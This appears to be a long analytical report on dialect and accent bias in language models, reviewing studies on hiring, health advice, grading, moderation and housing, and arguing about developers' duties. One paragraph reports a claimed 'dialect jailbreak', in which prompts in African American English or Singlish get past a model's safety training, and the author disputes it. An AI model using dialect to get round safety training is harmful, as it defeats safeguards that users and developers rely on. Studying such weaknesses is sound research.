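Recruiters rarely score one application in isolation, so *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) compared how models score tweets one at a time with how they score two versions of a tweet together. Three models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model, scored each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, which form six pairs of opposites such as intelligence and stupidity. The study used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann's team, so the two studies are not fully independent.

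The main measure is Cohen's d, the average difference in score between the two versions divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For articulation, it was between 0.59 and 0.69 when the models were given one tweet at a time. If the differences followed a bell curve, a value of 0.6 would mean that the standard version scored higher in about 73 pairs out of 100. The standard version scored better on nearly every trait, although many of the differences were small, and the one for determination was negligible.

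Showing a model both versions together increased the differences in most cases. For DeepSeek-V3, d rose by an average of 52 per cent, and the effect became large for every trait except determination. Kondapally and colleagues argue that this condition resembles shortlisting, and it does require the model to compare people. But the paired tweets differ in almost nothing except dialect, while real applications also differ in experience, education and much else. The increase also did not appear consistently in other versions of LLaMA.

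The paper's second measure, the "counterfactual fairness gap", is weaker evidence. It averages the size of the score differences and ignores their direction, so random variation pushes it above zero even for a model with no preference between dialects.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning LLaMA-3.1-8B to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the standard version. When the model saw one tweet at a time, the gap between the two versions' scores shrank for half of the traits, including laziness and incoherence, but grew for intelligence, articulation and four others. When it saw both versions together, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. A developer who tested a fine-tuned model only on single texts could therefore miss that it had become worse at comparing them. The paper lists the traits that improved in three places, but no trait appears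 on all three lists. Instructing the model to be fair sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but the results varied from run to run and with the wording of the instruction.

### German dialects and the effect of a label

The evidence so far concerns a dialect that Americans associate with race. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) reports similar effects where race is not the obvious explanation. More than 40 per cent of Germans speak a regional dialect. The researchers had GPT-4o translate 350 Wikipedia articles from seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, into standard German, and a native speaker checked the translations. They tested nine open models and GPT-5 mini.

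In the first task, a model read a text by each of two writers and assigned each adjective to one of them. In the second, it wrote short profiles of both writers and then made a recommendation, such as which writer should visit a career-fair stall hiring psychiatrists and which should visit one hiring farmworkers. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and 1 means every choice fits the stereotype. On the recommendations that tested for stereotypes about education, GPT-5 mini scored 0.91, so about 95 or 96 of every 100 choices followed the stereotype.

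That figure overstates how strongly the model holds the belief. The model had to send one writer to each stall and had only two texts with the same content to judge by, so even a slight leaning could decide nearly every case. The figure does show that the leaning is consistent. Damaged spelling does not explain the bias, which was weaker for every trait except friendliness when the researchers replaced the dialect text with standard German in which they had altered about half the words at random.

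Bui and colleagues also replaced the texts with a label, such as a statement that the writer uses the Alemannic dialect. In the recommendation task, label and text differed significantly in 52 cases, and the label produced more bias in 88 per cent of them. Kondapally and colleagues also report that naming AAE makes bias worse, but their detailed results support this mainly for two of the three models and only when the tweets appear side by side. With one tweet at a time, the label made LLaMA and DeepSeek somewhat less biased.

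Both teams say this contradicts Hofmann's result, in which mentioning race openly produced positive answers. But the later studies named a dialect, not a race. If preference training teaches models to be careful about particular words, it could easily cover "African American" and miss "Alemannic". The findings would then be consistent, and removing the label from an application would help only partly, because the writing would still identify the dialect.

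Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared stating an identity with using a dialect in requests for help. They asked two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 sentence openings on gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a profile such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others had no profile but gave the instruction in African American English or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The control prompts had no profile and used neither dialect.

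Qwen never refused. Gemma gave evasive answers to the profile of a Black man 630 times in about 2,200 prompts, often by asking for the full prompt. It did so 116 times for the AAE instruction, 95 times for the control and 16 times for Singlish. The researchers describe a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect gets past a model's safety training. For AAE, their counts suggest a simpler explanation, which is that leaving out the profile reduced evasions. The standard English control also left it out and had slightly fewer evasions than AAE, and only Singlish had fewer than the control.

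The replies to dialect were also a little more negative in tone. The paper treats this as a loss of protection, but in one example the reply to a dialect prompt said that a politician had been convicted of corruption, while the other replies mentioned only "legal trouble". Many users would prefer the plainer answer. Another weakness is that native speakers did not write the dialect prompts, and the AAE version contains the garbled phrase "hit with a me a quick lil'".

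### Accents

This report on writing also covers speech because many systems first turn it into text. According to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), the main transcription systems get words wrong much more often for Black speakers than for white speakers, and such systems are used by companies to score job interviews, by schools for reading tests, and by doctors to record visits. When the transcript is wrong, even a completely fair evaluator is working from a faulty record.

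Models that process speech directly can also score speakers unequally by accent. In a University of Washington study described in *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026), speakers with different accents read the same script for interviews and tests. Models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers. Pronunciation may be relevant to a test of spoken English, but the score in most job interviews should depend on what the applicant says.

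Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), one model answered between 78.75 and 80.5 per cent of questions correctly across American, British and Indian voices. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the advice that speech models gave to people with six accents. The models were equally respectful in 88 per cent of comparisons, but LFM2-Audio's average helpfulness score was 0.59 points lower for an Eastern European accent than for a southern British one. Qwen3-Omni's widest gap was 0.14 points, and a separate ranking exercise found no significant difference between any accent and the American one. The two papers suggest that a model can understand an accent well and still respond to it differently.

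### Hiring

Hiring is the only one of these settings with large-scale evidence from a real deployment, and that evidence concerns race. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, published by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes a study of 4 million applications from 3.4 million people to 150 employers. One vendor's tool screened all the applications. The researchers applied the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law that flags a job when one group is recommended at less than 80 per cent of the rate of the most successful group. If a tool recommends half of white applicants, for example, it should recommend at least 40 per cent of Black applicants.

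About 26 per cent of Black applicants and 15 per cent of Asian applicants had applied for positions where the tool failed this test for their group. If the tool had recommended both groups at the rate of the most successful group, it would have recommended 40,000 more of their applications. Pooling all positions hid the problem, because high rates for some jobs cancelled out low rates for others. An audit of dialect bias could hide the same kind of problem if it reported only one average.

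The study does not show that language caused any of this. The four-fifths rule compares groups without accounting for applicants' qualifications, and a tool can produce unequal rates for many reasons unrelated to how people write. The evidence on dialect in hiring therefore consists of simulations like those by Hofmann's and Bui's teams.

A narrow norm could also disadvantage applicants before anyone judges them, by leading chatbots to give them worse help. In *When 'I think' costs you*, Dobson (2026) reports research in which chatbots produced less polished workplace writing when prompts used phrasing more common among women. The research concerned a style rather than a dialect, and it did not test whether the writing affected employers' decisions.

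### Health advice and triage

Patients often describe symptoms informally. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) tested whether this affects treatment by changing the style, format or stated gender of patient descriptions while trying to keep the medical content the same. Models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did. Some of these changes may have been reasonable because, as the paper acknowledges, a change of style can hide or play down clinical information. The study is a simulation, but it is valuable because it includes a human comparison, which most work on dialect lacks. The style changes do not correspond to any particular dialect, so the result supports a general concern about wording more than a specific claim about, say, speakers of Nigerian English.

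A more reassuring paper, *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025), cites earlier case studies in which ChatGPT worked out plausible diagnoses from informal descriptions on social media. It attributes this to training on forums and health articles, where people describe illness in everyday words. This is consistent with the treatment results, since a model may correctly identify the complaint and still judge it less urgent because of how the patient describes it.

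The most serious warnings go beyond the data. In Brock University's *Research tackles AI bias against Pidgin English* (2025), the researcher Ogbuokiri warns that Pidgin speakers could be locked out of medical chatbots. This is an inference from bias in models, not a report of actual cases. A related risk is that a tool polishes a patient's message until the distress no longer shows, though this comes from how the tool edits language rather than how it judges it.

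### Education and grading

There is little evidence on grading. In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba asked GPT-4 to score the professionalism of texts from 1 to 10. The model scored the Nigerian English versions lower than the standard ones and described local features as errors or informalities. The study used only four pairs of texts, all from news broadcasting, so it is weak evidence of how a current model would grade a Nigerian student's essay.

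In a simulation of advice to students, Bui's team had models match two students preparing for an exam, one of whom wrote in dialect, with two study strategies, planning ahead and last-minute work. Across the scenarios about carelessness, including this one, the models tended to choose the stereotypical option for the dialect writer. A tutor that assumed a pupil was disorganised might offer that pupil less demanding work, but nobody in these studies observed a real tutor doing so.

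Whether a grading decision is biased also depends on the assignment. A teacher who sets an exercise in standard English can fairly deduct marks for departures from it. The same deduction in a history essay would be unfair unless the pupil knew that the variety of English would be assessed.

### Content moderation

Moderation systems can fail speakers of a language variety by removing harmless posts or by missing harmful ones. The best-known evidence concerns the first failure. Hofmann's and Bui's teams both cite studies in which hate-speech classifiers wrongly or disproportionately flagged text in African American English (AAE).

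*DIA-HARM* (2026) examined the second problem in disinformation detection. It used grammatical rules to convert existing test material into 50 dialects of English, then ran 16 detection models on the resulting 195,000 samples. F1 scores on human-written text fell by 1.4 to 3.6 per cent, but some models lost more than 33 per cent on material that mixed human and AI writing. The average drop is small, but it could still mean many errors on a platform with millions of posts. Rule-based conversion only approximates how people write, and a benchmark does not include the human reviewers and appeals that a platform may have.

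Equal treatment is harder to define here than in hiring. Udeze and Voigt found in *Language Choice in Nigerian Social Media Hate Speech* that people use Nigerian Pidgin disproportionately in offensive and hateful posts. Suppose that 10 per cent of Pidgin posts and 5 per cent of English posts on a platform are hateful. A perfect classifier would flag Pidgin posts twice as often, so unequal rates alone would not show bias. A fairer test compares how often the system wrongly flags harmless posts in each variety. A classifier trained on such data could easily fail this test by learning to treat Pidgin itself as a sign of hate.

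Brock University also mentions censored or closed accounts as a possible harm to Pidgin speakers. The studies above make that plausible, but they tested classifiers and did not examine what platforms did to accounts.

### Justice and housing

In criminal justice, the evidence about language models comes from two hypothetical trials in Hofmann's study. Real courts do not decide murder cases from a single tweet, and the experiment did not measure how much a defendant's dialect would matter alongside witnesses and forensic evidence. The parallel with human prejudice is still worrying. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners found a Black speaker's alibi less trustworthy, and the speaker more criminal, when he gave it in AAE. A model that summarised statements or assessed risk for a court could introduce the same prejudice into a case file, even if nobody asked it for a verdict.

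The stakes are also high in housing. Hofmann's team cites evidence that landlords discriminate against callers based on voice alone. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) describes a study in which Abdullah and Orji of Dalhousie University simulated such decisions. They wrote 260 sets of sentences, each with versions in standard American English, AAE, standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. They then had ten open models assess the writers as prospective tenants, neighbours and roommates by choosing between words such as "reliable" and "shady". The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

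The most useful part of the design is the comparison of Standard Nigerian English with Nigerian Pidgin. Standard Nigerian English has much more prestige in Nigeria, so the comparison shows how a model responds to status when the speakers' nationality stays the same. Comparing African American English with standard American English cannot separate prejudice about race from prejudice about prestige, because those varieties differ in both.

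### From a rating to a decision

Most of these studies measure what a model associates with a piece of text. An association harms someone only if several further things happen, and each is open to doubt.

A screening tool can penalise a variety of English only if applicants' text contains it. People who speak African American English at home often write job applications in standard English, so a test on tweets may overstate how much of the dialect such a tool would encounter. Hofmann's team partly answers this objection by noting that some employers analyse applicants' social media posts. Varieties such as Indian English also appear in formal writing, and a phrase like "revert back" could easily appear in a cover letter.

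The association must then affect the decision, which did not always happen in the German study. The models more often associated dialect writers with unfriendliness in the adjective task, but treated them as friendlier in the recommendation task. Ratings can also miss bias that appears in decisions, because training may teach a model to avoid insulting adjectives without changing whom it recommends. The size of the bias can vary with the task too, so a single test cannot cover every use. In a check with 24 speakers, *VIBE* (2026), a study of speech models, found that the effect of accent was about four times as large when the models gave advice as when they reviewed job candidates.

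The effect may also be weaker in hiring, because an application contains qualifications and experience, whereas a tweet gives a model almost nothing else to judge. But even a small effect can matter a great deal when an employer selects few people. Suppose a tool's scores follow a bell curve, and applicants who write in one variety score 0.2 standard deviations lower on average than equally good applicants who write in the standard one. If the cut-off lets through half of the standard writers, it lets through 42 per cent of the others, a ratio of 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If it lets through only the top 5 per cent of standard writers, it lets through about 3.3 per cent of the others, and the ratio falls to 0.65.

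Finally, Kondapally and colleagues acknowledge that their findings do not translate directly into outcomes, partly because institutions often have people review a model's output. How much protection this gives depends on the reviewer, who may share the model's bias. Research cited by Bui and colleagues finds that speakers of German dialects already earn less than speakers of standard German and do worse in hiring. A biased model might therefore treat an applicant no worse than a biased recruiter would, but recruiters vary, and an applicant rejected by one can try another. Stanford HAI reports that most American employers with screening tools rely on the same few vendors, and that in its data the same people were shut out wherever they applied.

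## Why should the duty fall on developers?

If many employers use the same few screening tools, and the vendors of those tools build on the same few language models, the companies that train the models are an obvious place to look for a remedy. But being well placed to fix a problem is different from having a duty to fix it. The case for a duty needs several premises:

1. Language models have a default norm and apply it to people who write differently. (Empirical)
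2. This default burdens speakers of some varieties more than others. (Empirical)
3. The extra burden is unfair, or harmful enough to matter. (Moral)
4. Developers can reduce it at reasonable cost. (Empirical as to the cost, moral as to what is reasonable)
5. Deployers, users, communities and states cannot reduce it as well on their own. (Empirical)
6. A company whose product puts an unfair burden on people ought to reduce it, if it can do so at reasonable cost and nobody else can do so as well. (Moral)

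It follows that developers ought to reduce the burden.

Premise 6 combines two reasons for holding someone responsible for a problem: causing it and being able to solve it. Some of developers' own choices add to the imbalance of the internet, which gives them a stronger duty than if they merely passed it on, as a library passes on the imbalance of publishing. For example, before training, they run text through automatic filters meant to discard low-quality pages. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), a study of an urban variety of Dutch, cites research by Gururangan and colleagues in which such filters disproportionately classed non-standard writing as low quality. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) points out that models also add to the imbalance by favouring frequent forms, which are usually those of prestige varieties.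 That paper reports no experiments, but the point follows from how pretraining works.

Developers also decide how a model divides text into tokens, which can make it more expensive for some users. In *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi give the example of a widely used older model that splits the English word "tokenization" into two tokens and its Irish equivalent, "ionchomharthú", into five. Providers often charge per token, and a model can handle only a limited number at once, so the Irish user pays more and has room for less text. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that most languages cost two to three times as much as English, and Odia, a language of eastern India, more than 15 times as much. These figures are for languages, and the difference may not apply to every dialect. The Indian English phrase "do the needful" should cost no more than an American phrase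 of the same length, because it consists of ordinary English words. The problem is more serious for dialects with their own spellings, such as the South Tyrolean German in the paper's title, which means "Do you understand me?"

### Why would an unequal burden be unfair?

Researchers tend to argue least for premise 3. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from 2019 to mid-2024 with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title. In 188 of them, researchers measured some kind of diversity, and in a large majority of those, they endorsed it without saying why it was good. Many of the papers were about other kinds of diversity, such as how varied a chatbot's answers are, so the finding is only partly about dialects. Still, the survey draws a useful lesson from Sarkar's comparison of how different fields justify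 diversity: people who value it for different reasons need to measure different things. There are at least four reasons to value diversity in language varieties, and they support different duties.

Equal service is the most modest argument for this duty. People who use the same product should get the same quality of help, whatever language variety they write in. A model that understood Nigerian English perfectly but always replied in standard English could meet this demand. The argument does not depend on any view about the worth of Nigerian English, so it is hard to reject, particularly for public services that people cannot get elsewhere.

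Developers should also respect speakers' identities. If a model changes "Respected Sir" to "Hello" without being asked, the edit implies that the writer's form of courtesy is a mistake. This is a good reason for models to edit with restraint, but a weaker reason for them to imitate users, since a bad imitation can itself be disrespectful.

A third argument is about fair participation. In *It's a Global Village (If You Speak the Right Language)*, Mor (2025) draws on the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who holds that a just society lets everyone take part in social life as peers. For Fraser, this requires that people have a fair share of resources (distribution), equal status without having to assimilate (recognition), and a say in decisions that affect them (representation). Mor argues that language models fail speakers of digitally marginalised languages on all three, because companies have little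 financial reason to invest in these languages, treat them as an afterthought in training and testing, and make decisions without their speakers. Machine translation gives these speakers access only through a dominant language, so in Mor's view it does not provide recognition.

Mor writes mainly about whole languages, and the argument changes when applied to dialects. Speakers of Indian English already have a model that understands most of what they write, so their complaint is more about recognition than distribution. Fraser also holds that recognition should address people's standing as full partners, not their group identity. A chatbot that writes excellent Singlish would therefore do little for Singaporeans if the same model marked down their job applications. Fraser's "all-affected principle" gives a claim to everyone governed by the same structure, wherever they live, which helps explain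 why a company in California might owe anything to a user in Lagos.

The last reason is that linguistic variety benefits people in general by preserving knowledge and ways of expressing things that others may want. Unlike the other three, this reason can conflict with what speakers want. A Nigerian lawyer who prefers standard English for letters slightly reduces the variety of written English, but it would be odd to ask the lawyer to write differently for everyone else's benefit. The value of variety therefore gives developers a reason to keep other styles available, but little reason to press them on anyone.

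### When does a change count as erasure?

Critics often describe the loss of a variety as "erasure", a word that could cover almost anything a model leaves out. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines erasure in six parts, which anyone alleging it should be able to fill in. One of the paper's examples is a news summary stating that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting", where a better summary would state that police officers shot and killed him. The definition also fits the office email from India that a model made "more professional".

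| Part of the definition | What it asks | In the edited email |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What has the model played down? | The deference in "kindly" and "do the needful" |
| Object of analysis | Where did this happen? | The edited text |
| Background conditions | What wider pattern should the model not repeat? | The treatment of Indian English as bad English |
| Base knowledge | What should the text reflect? | The writer's draft and the request to make it more professional |
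| Alternative | What would have been better? | A tidier sentence that keeps "kindly" |
| De-emphasis | How does the text differ from the alternative? | "Please" replaces "kindly", and the set phrase disappears |

Some complaints that a model erases a variety of English are mistaken. If a user never mentioned India or used Indian phrases, a letter the model writes for them from scratch does not erase Indian English merely because it lacks the word "kindly". Otherwise every letter would erase every variety except the one it was written in.

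The alternative is often the hardest part to specify, and Liu and colleagues found that researchers rarely specify it. They discuss a study of "geographic erasure" that compared how likely a model was to complete "I am from" with each country's name to that country's share of the world's English speakers. It is unclear why the two should match. It is also unclear what share of a model's office emails should contain "kindly". The definition works best for edits, where the writer's draft provides a comparison.

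It also leaves the moral question open, because the background conditions include the judgement that a pattern is unjust. Someone who thinks plain international English does no harm could accept all six parts and still deny that this email is a case of erasure.

### Could free choices still produce too much conformity?

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a group can end up worse off, even though users who accept a language model's suggestions presumably find them helpful.

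They describe a style by how often a writer uses each of a set of features. A writer has a preferred style r, the language model has a style q, and λ (between 0 and 1) is the pressure on the writer to conform. Each time the writer uses the language model, their style moves a fraction α of the way towards a mixture of r and q:

new style = (1 − α) × old style + α × [(1 − λ)r + λq]

The remaining distance to the mixture shrinks by the same proportion each time, so the writer's style eventually settles at:

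(1 − λ)r + λq

The value of α affects only how fast this happens.

If one writer prefers to use "kindly" in 80 per cent of requests, another prefers 20 per cent, and the language model uses it in 10 per cent, then with λ at 0.75 the first writer ends at 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 10 = 27.5 per cent and the second at 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 10 = 12.5 per cent. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 15. If α is 0.2, the first writer drops from 80 to 69.5 per cent after one round and to 61.1 after two, so the change in any single round looks modest.

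The example also illustrates premise 2. Both writers face the same pressure, but the first moves 52.5 points from their preferred style and the second only 7.5, because the second already wrote much like the language model. Thejaswi and colleagues assume that the loss from leaving one's preferred style grows with the square of the distance. On that assumption, the first writer's loss is 49 times the second's.

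So far q has been fixed, but a developer might instead keep retraining the language model on what its users write. If both writers' texts count equally, the model's use of "kindly" settles at 50 per cent and the writers' at 57.5 and 42.5 per cent, still 15 points apart. When everyone faces the same pressure, retraining changes the shared norm but does not keep people's styles any further apart than a fixed q would.

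The final norm depends on whose text the developer uses. If the second writer's text makes up 90 per cent of the new training data, the language model settles at 26 per cent. Unequal pressure has a similar effect. If the amounts of text are equal but λ is 0.9 for the first writer and 0.5 for the second, the model settles at 30 per cent instead of 50. The writer under more pressure puts less of their own style into the data, so they have less influence over the norm.

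Personalised models preserve more variety. Here each writer has their own copy of the model. A share ρ of the copy's new training data comes from that writer, and the rest comes from everyone. If ρ is two thirds and λ is again 0.75, the writers end at 65 and 35 per cent, a gap of 30 points. If ρ is 1, each copy eventually matches its user, and the writers return to 80 and 20 per cent. Thejaswi and colleagues simulated 100 writers with ten abstract features and found that final diversity rose from about 0.057 with no personalisation to 0.171 with full personalisation, on a scale where 0 means that everyone writes identically.

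The next step is to let writers choose λ for themselves. They weigh the benefit of writing like the language model, which makes them look clear and polished (b), against the cost of leaving their preferred style (c) and the value of being distinguishable from other writers (θ). If everyone has the same weights, the results are:

λ that each writer chooses = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

λ that is best for the group = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c)

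If the numerator of a fraction is negative, λ is 0. The second formula has 2θ because one writer's distinctiveness also benefits the others, by giving them someone to differ from. A writer who thinks only of their own interests ignores that benefit. Even a writer who refuses to conform loses something when the others conform.

With b = 4, c = 1 and θ = 1, writers choose a λ of 0.75, which means they keep a quarter of what sets their style apart from the language model's. The group would do best with a λ of 0.67, which means keeping a third. The "price of monoculture" is the diversity at the best λ divided by the diversity at the λ writers choose. Diversity here depends on squared distances, so the ratio is (0.33 / 0.25)², or about 1.8. If θ is 2, writers choose a λ of 0.67, although the group would do best if nobody conformed, and the ratio rises to 9.

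These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The formulas for chosen and best conformity apply only when writers depart from the language model's style in unrelated ways, so they do not cover two people who differ only over "kindly". In the model, preferences never change, and colleagues, teachers and books have no influence. The simulations use invented data, and the researchers do not present their settings as estimates of real behaviour. Excess conformity appears only because the model assumes that people value being different. If they do not (θ = 0), conformity is useful and never excessive.

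Thejaswi and colleagues note that readers may enjoy variety, which would make the loss larger. But readers also save effort when everyone writes alike, and the model counts this benefit only as far as it rewards the writer. If the model included the full benefit to readers, it might imply that writers conform too little in some settings, such as safety instructions.

The mathematics therefore shows that individual choice can produce too much conformity, but not that it does. It helps with premise 5 mainly by showing what each party controls. A developer chooses q, the mix of training data and the degree of personalisation, while an individual user cannot change any of these for everyone else. But employers, teachers and reviewers also affect λ, so developers could not restore variety alone.

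### Deployers and users

Deployers have the clear advantage of knowing the setting. A clinic in Lagos understands its patients better than a distant developer does. It can give a model standing instructions, choose a different model, have staff check the results, or decide not to use a model for triage.

A deployer cannot redo the original training. Some deployers can fine-tune a model, but in the experiment by Kondapally and colleagues, fine-tuning reduced dialect bias on some traits and increased it on others. If the work were left to deployers, thousands of organisations would also repeat the same tests, many of them without a linguist.

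Users can ask for the style they want, and this sometimes works, as it did for AAE in the experiment by Kou and colleagues. But they have to know that they can ask, while speakers of the standard variety get their own style without asking. Prompting also doesn't help where the stakes are highest, because a job applicant cannot instruct an employer's screening tool.

Prompting also seems to do little to align models with cultural norms. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested six models built for India and six global ones. One test used 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans differ, and scored each model from −1 (fully American) to +1 (fully Indian). Telling the Indian models to answer as an average person in India moved their scores by only 0.02 on average, and writing the whole prompt in Hindi moved them by 0.06.

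### Can communities and states build their own?

Locally built models would suit communities better and also give them control. *Aligning AI with Culture*, in Communications of the ACM, describes several efforts. Masakhane, a network for African languages, has more than 1,000 participants from 30 countries. The Brazilian company Maritaca adapts open models to Portuguese and to Brazilian norms. BharatGen, which the Indian government launched in 2024, trained a model from scratch with a quarter of its data in Indian languages, compared with about 0.01 per cent in typical large models. The article also lists obstacles, including a lack of money, limited data and disagreement over who should govern the models.

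*Fluent but Foreign* reports discouraging results for six models built for Indians. Under the default prompt, all six were farther from India than the United States was on a map of national values based on ten questions from the World Values Survey. The paper also compared four of the models with the global models they were adapted from. Accuracy on questions about Indian customs fell in three cases, by about 2 to 12 percentage points, and rose by less than 3 points in the fourth.

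The researchers then had 115 Indians write short texts, most with suggestions from either GPT-4o or Sarvam-M, the best of the Indian models. Both models' suggestions made the writing more Western or more exotic. The researchers blame a shortage of text rooted in Indian culture, especially for pretraining.

These results suggest that a team that adapts a global model inherits much of its default, which makes the original developer's choices matter more. They do not show that local models cannot work, because the Indian models tested were small, several were adaptations of global ones, and BharatGen's was not among them. The tests also measured values and customs, so they are weak evidence of whether a model would leave "kindly" unchanged.

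Local adaptation has worked better on a narrower task. About 300,000 people in the Italian province of South Tyrol speak a German dialect in daily life, and broadcasters and archives there have recordings to transcribe. Platzgummer and colleagues describe how a local project fine-tuned Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, to transcribe the dialect into written standard German. The share of wrong words fell from 56 to 12 per cent. The project's success depended on the community, which had a clear need for transcription, and on OpenAI, which had left the project free to modify its model.

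Platzgummer and colleagues say that only big technology companies have enough computing power to close the gap between dialects and standard varieties. This is too strong, since they also mention Europe's public supercomputers, and BharatGen trained its own model. Premise 5 is most defensible in the weaker form that others can do a great deal, but much of it will be slow, costly or incomplete if the large developers do nothing.

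### Four objections

One objection is that this would cost developers too much. The world has about 7,000 languages and far more dialects, and no company can serve all of them equally. But some of the necessary work is cheap. Platzgummer and colleagues report that MMLU-ProX, an expert-checked benchmark covering 29 languages, cost nearly $80,000 to develop. That is less than $3,000 per language, which is a small sum for a leading developer, though perhaps not for a small language association.

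But a gap remains after developers measure it, and closing it may make the model worse for other users. One of the Indian models gained 2.6 points on questions about India but lost 8.5 on questions about the United States. The best reply is that premise 4 requires only reasonable sacrifices. Developers could start with filters that discard too much and with uses in which errors do serious damage. They also have commercial reasons to act, because the markets for English and Mandarin are nearly full. Those reasons are strong for Indian English but weak for a dialect with 300,000 speakers, so a moral duty would make the most difference for dialects that small.

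Developers are responsible for their part in the outcome even though others contributed to it. Schools taught the standard, writers produced the text, labellers chose between answers and an employer bought the tool, so it may seem unfair to single out the developer. But holding a developer responsible for its filter does not mean holding it responsible for colonial schooling.

The objection works better as a warning about what happens when nobody is clearly answerable. *Culturally-Grounded Governance for Multilingual Language Models* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) names weak accountability to marginalised language communities as one of three main problems in governing multilingual models. Mor points out that social media platforms let users appeal against decisions, but AI companies had no comparable channel for complaints about language. Dividing responsibility among many parties is a reason to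 specify who must answer a complaint.

**Companies should not be arbiters of culture.** *Culture, Language, and Generative Language Models*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, explains the basis for this worry. Nearly everyone agrees that speech should be honest, relevant and considerate, but cultures differ on what this means in practice. A blunt request is normal in one place and rude in another, so fine-tuning always imposes somebody's conventions.

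In the survey questions that Agarwal and colleagues used, 53 per cent of Indian respondents said that military rule would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 17 per cent of Americans. The model Sarvam-M put almost all its probability on "very bad". It is far from obvious that a company should change the model's answer to match Indian opinion.

One reply is that a company that does nothing still imposes a norm, because its model has to write in some way. That is true, but deliberate intervention would not necessarily be better, since it could produce caricatures or flatter majorities. A better reply is that developers can accommodate differences in wording without taking sides on differences of opinion. For example, a model can leave an Indian writer's "kindly" in place without its developer taking a position on military rule.

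The opinion article suggests that communities should write their own training examples, that developers should record where these examples come from, and that open models should be available in both their unaligned and aligned versions. The last proposal would reduce the power of any one company, but it would also release models without safety training. The article justifies it by claiming that fine-tuning generally cannot be reversed. That claim seems too strong for writing style, since Kou and colleagues recovered much of a suppressed language variety with a single instruction.

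**A common standard is useful.** It lets a Kenyan, a Scot and a Brazilian read the same manual, and it helps people who learned English as a second language. This is a serious objection to models that write in many varieties by default, but a weak one to the other demands, because a model can understand every variety and judge its speakers fairly while writing in only one. When a model edits text, whether it should apply the common standard depends on the reader. A writer preparing an international manual may well want local phrases removed, but a writer emailing a colleague in Mumbai probably does not.

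### How the duty might be divided

The argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. A model that misreads people or scores them lower because of their language variety treats them worse than others, which is unfair on the principle of equal service alone. Developers should have a nearly strict duty to prevent this in socially sensitive uses. The argument is next strongest for reducing unrequested edits, which developers can do without adopting anyone's culture. It is weakest for writing in a user's variety by default, because that case depends on what speakers want and on the disputed value of diversity. Here developers owe at most a good option for those who ask.

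It also matters whether a model imposes a burden or fails to provide a benefit. A developer is responsible for the harm if its model marks down Nigerian applicants, but a model that cannot write South Tyrolean leaves a need unmet, and meeting that need is a more natural use of public money.

Mor divides the duty similarly, drawing on the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, which are not legally binding. States have the larger duty, which includes paying for data and tests in neglected languages. Companies have a more moderate duty to look for harm from their products, reduce it and hear complaints. Mor also expects more of dominant companies than of small ones.

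| Party | What it controls | What it could reasonably owe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training text, filters, tokens, preference data, default style | Find and reduce unequal understanding and judging, avoid unrequested changes, publish known gaps |
| Deployer | Choice of model, instructions, the decision to use it | Test the product on the people it serves, offer human review, avoid unsuitable uses |
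| User | Their own requests | Nothing beyond saying what they want |
| Community | Knowledge of the variety, consent to the use of its texts | Nothing, though it should have the chance to advise, check and build |
| State | Law, public funds, public services | Pay for what companies will not provide, and check the tools it uses itself |

The table lists no duty for communities because they did not create the problem, and asking them to solve it unpaid would add to their burden. Involving them also has risks. Platzgummer and colleagues warn that companies may simply extract a community's language data, and that community reviewers may start policing what counts as authentic speech.

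Developers who publish known gaps help others meet their own duties. A hospital cannot sensibly choose between two models unless it knows how much worse each one understands its patients' English. Platzgummer and colleagues therefore propose that governments require developers to report the "dialect gap", the drop in performance when a model works with a dialect. Reporting this gap may be the most that the developer of an open model can do after release, since anyone can modify the model and use it for purposes the developer never tested.

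## Do speakers want a model to write the way they do?

Whether a developer should make a model reply in a user's own variety depends largely on whether users would welcome it. Most research on this concerns African American English (AAE). It suggests that many speakers want a model to understand AAE but prefer it to answer in standard English, at least in the situations researchers have studied so far.

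### An experiment with two assistants

Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, recruited 498 Black Americans who said they often used AAE and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who said they often used queer slang, such as "throwing shade" for a subtle insult. Each person watched two short videos and answered ten deliberately hard questions about each, such as what colour watch a woman was wearing.

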